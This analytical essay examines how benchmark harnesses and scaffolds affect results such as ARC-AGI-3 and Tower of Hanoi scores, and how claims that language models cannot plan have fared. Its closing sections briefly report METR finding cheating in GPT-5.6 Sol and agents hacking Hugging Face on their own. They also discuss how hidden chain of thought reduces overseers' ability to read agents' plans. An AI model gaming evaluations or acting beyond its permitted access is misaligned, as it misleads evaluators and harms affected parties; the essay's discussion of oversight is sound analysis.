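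The Foundation also tested scaffolds whose builders had seen only three public games. One, from a team at Duke University, let the model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without this scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the scaffold.

The Foundation concluded that models could perceive the games and use the interface well enough, since one model had nearly mastered TR87. It also concluded that scaffolds were a poor measure of progress, because their gains didn't carry over to unseen games. BP35 supports the second conclusion, but TR87 doesn't, because it wasn't one of the three games the scaffold's builders had seen.

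The first conclusion is also premature. The scaffold changed how the model could access its own history, so the jump to 97.1% could be due to poor handling of that history in the plain test.

Results from the Duke team's later scaffold, PRO-LONG, support this reading. PRO-LONG writes every move and the resulting board to a log, which the model can search with ordinary tools, and it includes no strategies for particular games. Fox and colleagues tested the same coding agent with and without the log, and found that the log raised average scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model.

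With PRO-LONG's log, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%, compared with 0.5% on the official test in March. These figures come from different games, and PRO-LONG also adds Python, which the official test doesn't allow. But Opus 4.6 came out before the benchmark's launch, so training on the published games probably doesn't explain the difference.

### From under 1% to 30%

In March 2026, Opus 4.6's 0.5% was the best score of any leading model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better when the Foundation tested them later that spring. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation went through 160 replays and found three common failures:

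- The models noticed what a key did but didn't work out the general rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth move how to turn a container and how to dip it in paint, but never combined the two.
- They mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger.
- They cleared a level without understanding why, then failed on the next one.

The Foundation treated all three as weaknesses of the models. But a model that had to work out the game from scratch at every move could fail in the same ways, and replays from a single set-up can't distinguish the two explanations.

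The first sign of a problem with the test setup came in June. The test carried only a model's visible reply over to the next move. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, so they had no notes to use on later moves, while other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies. The Foundation rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

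Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% with the new prompt. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) called a new high.

### What the test was discarding

Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the test setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the test also deleted the oldest messages.

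OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and compacts the conversation when it grows too long. Its engineers turned on both features and ran Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning at each move. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but both features were already available to any paying developer.

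These figures are for the public games, while the official 7.8% and 30.2% are for the semi-private ones. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* therefore relies on comparing scores from different sets of games. The Foundation's launch paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder.

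Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem. It compares Opus 5's score on 25 games in the company's own scaffold with the official score of 30.2%, but the two tests differ in games, tools and memory.

OpenAI changed two settings at once, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated their effects for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The comparison started from the Standard harness, which is the official test, and ended with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the context features that a model's developer provides.

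| Set-up | Old messages | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Deleted | Yes | No | 9% |
| Standard harness with summaries | Summarised | Yes | No | 63% |
| The same without the invitation | Summarised | No | No | 36% |
| Provider Adapter harness | Summarised | No | Yes | 72% |

Summarising old messages closed most of the gap, even though the model never saw its earlier private reasoning. The share due to keeping the reasoning is much less certain, because each score comes from one run per game. In one game, two runs of the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. For another set-up, counting a different run would change the 36% in the table to 50%. The four games were also ones where the Provider Adapter was known to help.

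Lencevicius also tested the effect of lost history in a simpler experiment. GPT-6 Luna saw a fact early in a task, and the scaffold deleted the message containing it before the model needed it to choose among ten options. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 attempts. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, about as often as it would have by guessing. A model in ARC-AGI-3 usually can't look up lost history either, because the current board no longer shows the experiments from which it learned the rules.

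### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores for both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

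Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, those scores come from different harnesses, and the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But that headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra scored much higher than Sol in either harness. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning kept and compaction on, so those features don't produce a near-perfect score by themselves.

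The low scores of early 2026 therefore had two causes. The models of that time were worse than later ones at working out unfamiliar games, and the test deleted much of what they had worked out. Anyone who took the scores as a measure of the models alone would have overestimated how far the models were from solving the games.

The second cause also affected some models more than others. A model that has learned to keep its reasoning private writes short replies, so it loses almost all of that reasoning when a scaffold keeps only the replies. A model that includes its reasoning in its replies loses much less. This may be why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With private reasoning turned off, it may have put more of its reasoning in the reply, which the harness preserved.

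Models can thus come to depend on having their reasoning kept, just as they depend on the tools they trained with. The effect varies with the task:

- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning added about 2% to 5% for Qwen models on a test of multi-turn tool calls.
- In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent that reasoned afresh at every turn rarely broke the task's rules, and keeping its old reasoning changed little.
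- *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of conversation, and keeping its reasoning lowered the average result in three of them.

### A common interface or the model as deployed

ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness. The harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes comparison between companies easier, and it leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

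OpenAI argues that a test should run a model with the settings people actually use, because otherwise it measures a system that nobody uses. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark, but he accepted general settings that any customer can turn on, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and cost are clear.

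Comparing the model with human testers supports OpenAI's position on memory and the Foundation's on tools. The testers remembered their earlier moves and ideas, so a test that deletes a model's reasoning denies it something every human player had. But PRO-LONG let Astra write maze solvers and simulators for individual games, while the testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The Foundation therefore treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

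The Foundation decided to report labeled scores from both harnesses. This is better than choosing one, because the Standard score shows how well a model performs when it has to write its own notes, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, though this summary table doesn't show which harness was used for each figure.

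### Apple's Tower of Hanoi

An earlier dispute turned on output length instead of memory. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least

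$$2^N - 1$$

moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The models had no tools and had to list every move in one answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks almost every time but failed completely with ten. Shojaee and colleagues described this as a collapse in accuracy. They also found that models reasoned less as the puzzles approached that point, although the models had tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

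Critics quickly objected that the longest answers exceed the model's output limit. Lawsen made this argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude as a co-author. Lawsen later said the paper began as a joke and contained mistakes. The objection is right for the largest puzzles. At about ten tokens per move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, while Apple allowed 64,000. But ten disks take only about 10,000, so the limit can't explain the failures at that size.

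Some models deliberately cut the list of moves short, with a note that the pattern continued and the full list would be too long. Apple's grading counted this as a failure to solve the puzzle, although it may only have been a refusal to write out a thousand moves.

Errors that build up over many steps, as in long multiplication, explain some of the remaining collapse. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, its success rate would fall from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight and almost zero with ten. But this doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

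Lawsen's best point was about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. Apple had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a solvable version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Neither the output limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain that failure.

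In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests behind Apple's two most disputed results. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. For the Tower of Hanoi, they let models give the solution a few moves at a time so that output length was no longer a problem, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks. This suggests that the River Crossing result came largely from the test, while the Tower of Hanoi result came partly from a real weakness in the models.

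Other replies gave the models tools. Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and the models wrote one easily. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad and found that reasoning models then outperformed ordinary ones at every level of difficulty.

These results matter to anyone who wants the puzzle solved, but they don't refute Apple's narrower finding. The Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it mostly tests whether the model remembers it. Apple was testing whether a model could carry out hundreds of steps without losing its place.

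### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues showed that a small model could carry out far more steps if a scaffold divided them up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system called MAKER, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. That takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning training. MAKER worked as follows:

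1. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one.
2. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.
3. It kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, then made that move and went on to the next.

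If each vote is right with probability p, and votes are independent, the chance of choosing the right move is approximately

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \big(\frac{1-p}{p}\big)^k}$$

Suppose p, the chance that a single vote is correct, is 99.8%. With one vote per move, the chance of finishing a million moves without an error is almost zero. It rises to about 1.5% if a move must lead by two votes to be accepted, and to about 99% if it must lead by three, as in MAKER. The scaffold removes nearly all the errors because the model makes few of them and seldom repeats the same one.

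MAKER shows that a model that fails over a long run of moves may still be able to make each one. But the scaffold divided the task and supplied the rule for every move, so GPT-4.1 mini didn't have to plan. Apple also gave its models an algorithm, and they still failed, which suggests that their difficulty lay mainly in following a procedure through one very long answer. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models.

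### A short diagnostic procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a failure belongs to the model or to the test can take four steps:

1. **Hold the model fixed and change one part of the delivery.** The part could be the output limit, the treatment of old messages or the wording of the prompt. If two parts change together, as in OpenAI's experiment, the result won't show which one mattered. Each version needs several runs, since a single game of ARC-AGI-3 can vary by 40 points from one run to the next.
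2. **Check that the change supplies no knowledge of the task.** A log of the model's own moves passes this check, while a recording of human moves fails it. MAKER's rule for the next move is acceptable in a test of whether a model can follow a known procedure, but not in a test of whether it can find one.
3. **Test on tasks that the scaffold's builders haven't seen.** If the gain disappears there, it probably came from the builders' knowledge. If it remains, the original failure was at least partly due to the test. If no change of delivery helps, a limit of the model becomes more likely, but only as far as the tester has tried the plausible changes.
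4. **Repeat the test on the next model, with and without the change.** Opus 4.6 scored zero on BP35 with and without the Duke scaffold, which looked like a limit of the model. Within months, Claude Fable 5 averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games with PRO-LONG, counting the better run where a game had two. A zero on any one game would have capped that average at 96%, so Fable 5 must have made progress on BP35 too.

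## What absorption does to claims that language models cannot do something

A zero that disappears within months is a reason to distrust a common inference. A model fails at a task, and someone concludes that language models cannot do it. The history of absorption supports an argument against that step:

1. A bare model of some date fails at a task.
2. The same model does the task, or comes much closer, when a scaffold supplies a missing function.
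3. Developers have often trained functions of that kind into later models.
4. So the failure may describe only that generation of models.

The argument weakens the case for a permanent limit. It doesn't prove that any particular ability will arrive.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a model's failure at a task suggests that the task is permanently beyond language models. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that the limit is permanent and that later training could teach the task. If the limit is permanent, today's model is certain to fail. If today's model would fail at a teachable task only 20% of the time, seeing it fail raises the probability of a permanent limit from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. But models usually fail at teachable tasks until someone trains them to do those tasks. If they fail 90% of the time, the same failure raises the probability only to 53%.

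The third premise holds mainly for decision policies, since training can't supply outside information such as this morning's invoices.

### Whether language models can plan

Planning is a good test of the argument because critics built a benchmark early and kept using it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) adapted problems from a competition for planning software. The best known is Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but renames the objects and actions. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on having read about blocks should do worse.

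Two years later, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The best model they tested, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59% of the Blocksworld problems, and no model solved more than 4.3% of the renamed ones. They concluded that the models were retrieving roughly similar plans instead of working out new ones. They also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own.

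Their remedy was a scaffold called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, outside checkers test it, and the scaffold returns their criticisms to the model until a plan passes. In an earlier test, this approach had solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The table also includes their group's later result for DeepSeek's R1. The prompts contained no examples for any of the models.

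| System | Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | The same problems renamed | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% | $1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not given |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 42.6% | $2.07 |
| Fast Downward, a planning program | 100% | 100% | almost nothing |

o1-preview still had clear weaknesses. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible, it recognised only 27 of them and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

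Newer models can solve far larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three leading planning programs, given half an hour per task, solved 234.

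After Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised the puzzle in four of the eight domains, so exposure during training may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the original names. Such a small drop is hard to explain if the model was relying on familiar words to retrieve solutions.

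The claim that language models can't plan by themselves has therefore not held up for tasks like these. The 2024 claim about self-verification has not held up either, and neither has the similar finding by Huang and colleagues.

Absorption does not refute the claim that language models offer no guarantees when they plan. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) call planning directly with a language model "unsound and incomplete by their very nature", and recommend having models write the planning software instead. Corrêa and colleagues agree that their models offer neither guarantee. They add that conventional planners are still far cheaper to run and have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

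Kambhampati's position has moved. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) still describes reasoning models as brittle and overconfident, and proposes using them to generate better candidate plans inside LLM-Modulo. But it also explains their improvement as absorption. In its account, reasoning training uses a checker to select good attempts, which partly "compiles" the checker's signal into the model, a process the paper calls "train time LLM-Modulo". The 2024 paper had already suggested that plans approved by outside checkers would make good training data.

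### Errors that compound with every token

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, gave a more general reason to expect failure. In lecture slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

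If e is 1%, the probability falls to 50% after about 70 tokens. LeCun called models that write one token after another "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread on X, copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can reduce e, but wrote that it can't eliminate the problem while models work token by token.

The formula is correct if its assumptions are. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Miranda proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track, in which recovery is possible. If r is the chance of recovering at each step, the chance of being on track after n steps is

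$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-r-e)^n$$

With e at 1% and r at 10%, the chance of being on track settles at about 91% however long the work goes on. LeCun's formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps, because it calculates the chance that every token is right, not the chance that the work ends on track. The chance of ending on track is usually more relevant for a reasoning model, because the model can write down a wrong step, notice the mistake and still give a correct answer.

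Even if a model can't recover from errors, the formula sets no practical limit until someone supplies a value for e, the error rate per step. At one error in a million steps, the probability of success would fall to a half only after almost 700,000 steps. One of the valid plans that GPT-5 wrote for Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 steps. Without recovery, at least an even chance of completing it would require an error rate of no more than about 0.04% per step, and with an e of 1% the chance would be practically zero. This was GPT-5's longest plan, so it doesn't show what the model can usually do.

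The prediction that models could not give long, correct answers without a major redesign was wrong. They still write one token at a time, but their answers have become longer and better. The claim that e, the chance of an error at each token, never reaches zero still holds, and it is another reason to use outside checks where a single error would be serious.

LeCun still uses the argument. *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (PPC Land) reports that slides from a September 2025 seminar repeated the formula and added "assuming independence of errors". But his emphasis has shifted to the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts how the world will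 change after an imagined action, which makes it useful for planning.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, whose sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on the talk, gives his evidence that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a fully self-driving car. The planning results don't refute this claim, because their task descriptions specify exactly what each action does. But the claim is much narrower than LeCun's position in 2024, when his slides listed maths and planning among the things language models were not good for.

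### Marcus on hybrid systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, such as logic, explicit rules and ordinary code. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. In his July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus counts models that use tools as evidence for this view. For example, Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself, 38.6% with tools such as code execution and web search, and 44.4% in a version with several agents.

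Marcus later called Claude Code the biggest advance since GPT-4 and "the most neurosymbolic thing I have ever seen". In the same post, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code, and wrote that it was "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs".

This position contains two claims. The first is that the best systems will combine neural networks with symbolic tools. This has held up well, and it agrees with the finding that external resources and enforced guarantees stay outside the weights. The second is that a neural network can't reason or plan reliably without such tools. The planning results from Corrêa and colleagues count against this claim, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools turned off, solved more tasks than the best symbolic planner. But the planners did better in four of the eight domains, so whether the model plans reliably is still debatable.

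The successful claim is also too broad to test easily. Any model that can run Python counts as neurosymbolic, and nearly every major product now has that ability. Lines of code are a poor measure too, since they include code that draws the interface or handles permission requests. It is more informative to ask which part determines the system's decisions, and in a trained agent the weights determine most of them.

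Marcus's current view is fairly moderate. In another post, he wrote that he doesn't consider the labs' use of scaffolds and symbolic tools a failure. His newsletter essay *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes hybrids as a starting point, not a panacea, and discusses a purpose-built hybrid that used almost a hundred times less energy than the neural system it was compared with. That energy saving, like the cost of planning with Gemini, supports a claim about efficiency that absorption doesn't weaken.

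### When a definition protects a claim

Someone defending an old claim that language models can't do something can reply that the system that did it isn't a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues took this view of o1, calling it a "Large Reasoning Model" that was "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. They guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought before answering, though OpenAI had kept the details secret. François Chollet similarly said that describing o1 as a language model was like describing AlphaGo as a convolutional network, when AlphaGo was a search program that ran its networks thousands of times per move.

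That is a fair point about AlphaGo, and perhaps about services such as OpenAI's "pro" mode, if they run a search on the provider's servers. But DeepSeek released R1's weights four months after o1-preview, so anyone could see how it worked. R1 has the architecture of an ordinary language model and writes one token after another, with no outside search, yet it almost matched o1-preview on Blocksworld. In their 2025 article, Kambhampati and colleagues accepted that this kind of training changes only which text the model is likely to write, not what the model is when it runs.

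A new definition can still be a useful clarification. "A transformer that writes its answer without intermediate steps" describes a real class of systems, and complexity theory gives reasons to expect limits on it. Such a definition should refer to something an outsider can check, such as whether the system has tools or writes intermediate steps, and it should apply to failures as well as successes.

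A critic who would count a system's failure against language models must also count its success in their favour. When Apple reported that reasoning models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, Marcus asked in the title of an essay whether this was a knockout blow for LLMs. He can consistently exclude the successes of models that run code, since the models Apple tested had no tools. But the planning results also came from models without tools, so his claim covers them.

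Whether a system is called a reasoning model or a hybrid matters little to someone who wants to know what next year's products will do. If a company's next system can plan a cyberattack, it is equally dangerous under either name.

### Forgotten failures and missing checkers

Any history of absorption is likely to overstate how often it happens. Step-by-step reasoning is a well-known success, but companies rarely publish their failed attempts to train a function into a model. Published failures include small models that couldn't copy a search and models that forgot most of twenty facts taught one after another. Nobody knows how many failures are unpublished, so the share of scaffold functions that end up in the weights can't be estimated from the known successes.

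Lists written in advance help with this problem. LeCun's 2024 slides named seven things that language models were not good for: factual and consistent answers, recent information, proper behaviour, reasoning, planning, maths and the use of tools. Developers have since trained models to do the last four well. Models have also learned when to look up recent information, though it still comes from outside the model. Factual consistency and proper behaviour remain unreliable. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. Four or five out of seven is a high rate for less than three years, but many people were already working on these well-known weaknesses, so the rate for less prominent ones may be lower.

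Another objection is that absorption may work only for tasks whose results software can check. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that most documented gains of reasoning models are on such tasks. They also argue that a model trained on problems of one size soon gets worse as the problems get larger, so developers have to repeat the training for each new range of sizes. They call this "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

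This objection is partly right, and the slow progress on jobs like video editing fits it. But the range of tasks that can be scored can grow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained models on another model's judgments where no exact check existed. Developers can also build new checkers, as they did for mathematics by translating proofs into Lean. The lack of a good way to score a task is a useful reason to expect slow progress, but it reflects current training methods, not what a language model could learn.

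It is also unclear how far skills transfer from checkable tasks to others. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's jump in planning probably came from its reasoning training, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether that training included planning problems or how large they were, so outsiders can't tell whether the model learned a general skill or practiced on similar puzzles.

### Unhobbling and the next model's dangers

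Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a forecast around a version of this argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In Aschenbrenner's view, models learn many abilities that simple obstacles keep them from using. Step-by-step reasoning, tools and scaffolds remove some of these obstacles, a process Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". The essays predicted that three further changes would turn chatbots into something like remote workers: enough context to learn about a job, the ability to think for much longer, and full use of a computer.

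OpenAI released a model that thought for much longer within months, and developers have since trained agents to use a computer for hours. Models have made less progress at learning a job, despite much longer context windows, as Patel's complaints about continual learning show. Aschenbrenner was therefore mostly right about the direction, but models still lack the ability to learn a job, which current training handles worst.

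The word "unhobbling" also implies that the ability is already in the model, and the results of Yue and colleagues and of ProRL differ on this point. Forecasters can expect better models without settling it, but it affects how much warning people get. Testers may be able to find an ability that is already present by using a good scaffold or many attempts, but their tests of the current model could miss one that further training has to create.

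LeCun, who isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done what people asked in badly designed sandboxes. Absorption doesn't undermine his argument, because it relies on an enforced guarantee and not on something models can't do. But his argument does depend on companies building better sandboxes than the ones he criticises.

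Others have argued that scaffolds themselves make AI safer. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) considers agents that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals and plans as ordinary text. A person can read what such an agent is trying to do and predict its behaviour much as they would predict another person's. The paper contrasts these agents with ones trained by reinforcement learning, which may learn the wrong goal from a badly chosen reward and store it in weights that people can't read. Kirk-Giannini later stressed that the argument is about humans losing control of AI, not about people misusing it.

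Absorption weakens this case because it moves the plan from the scaffold into the model's own reasoning. In an early agent such as AutoGPT, the scaffold stored the plan as text and pasted it into the next prompt. A person could read it, change a line and expect the agent to act differently. A reasoning model does much of its planning in its chain of thought, which companies often hide from users. As models get better at reasoning without writing, some of the plan may not appear in text.

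Even a visible chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues examined models trained on records of search algorithms. Many of the searches these models wrote out contained invalid steps, yet some of those searches still ended in the right answer. A plan stored by a scaffold is more informative because the scaffold passes it to the model as an instruction, although the model might not follow it either.

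The training method also matters, because developers moved tool use and long-task behaviour into the weights largely through reinforcement learning, whose risks Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows how far a model's behaviour can diverge from what its users want.

A commenter on a forum version of the paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked whether their kind of agent would be too slow to compete. The answer seems to be yes for step-by-step reasoning and much of planning, since developers replaced hand-written loops with trained behaviour that worked better. Part of the safety case remains, because agents still receive their tasks in ordinary language, keep notes in files and send readable messages to subagents, and software can log every tool call. These records show what an agent did and some of what it intended, but they show less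 than the 2023 argument assumed.

### A form for limit claims

A limit claim lasts longer, and is more useful when it fails, if it states five things: the model and date, the permitted delivery, the task, the supposed reason for the failure, and what would refute that reason. The claim that language models can't plan could have taken this form in 2024:

| Part | The planning claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
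| Model and date | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and four other chat models, as tested by mid-2024 |
| Delivery | One prompt in plain English with at most one example, no tools and a single answer |
| Task | Write a valid plan for Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best model solves 59%, or 4.3% when the names are changed |
| Reason | The models retrieve familiar plans and can't assemble new ones from the rules |
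| What would refute the reason | A model that writes one token at a time, without tools, solves most problems in a varied set of new tasks with random names |

The first three rows record an experiment, and no later model can make them false. Only the reason predicts anything about other models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met the condition in the last row by solving 231 of 360 renamed tasks. A critic could reply that the model recognised some of the puzzles, and could narrow the condition to unfamiliar domains. This revision would be fair if the critic made it before testing the next model.

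The surviving claim about guarantees fits the same form, but its first row covers any model, of any date, that draws its plan from learned probabilities with no outside check. The task is to return only valid plans, and to find one whenever one exists, for every problem in a domain. The reason is that training makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. A higher benchmark score wouldn't refute this claim, but a proof that a particular model never errs in that domain would.
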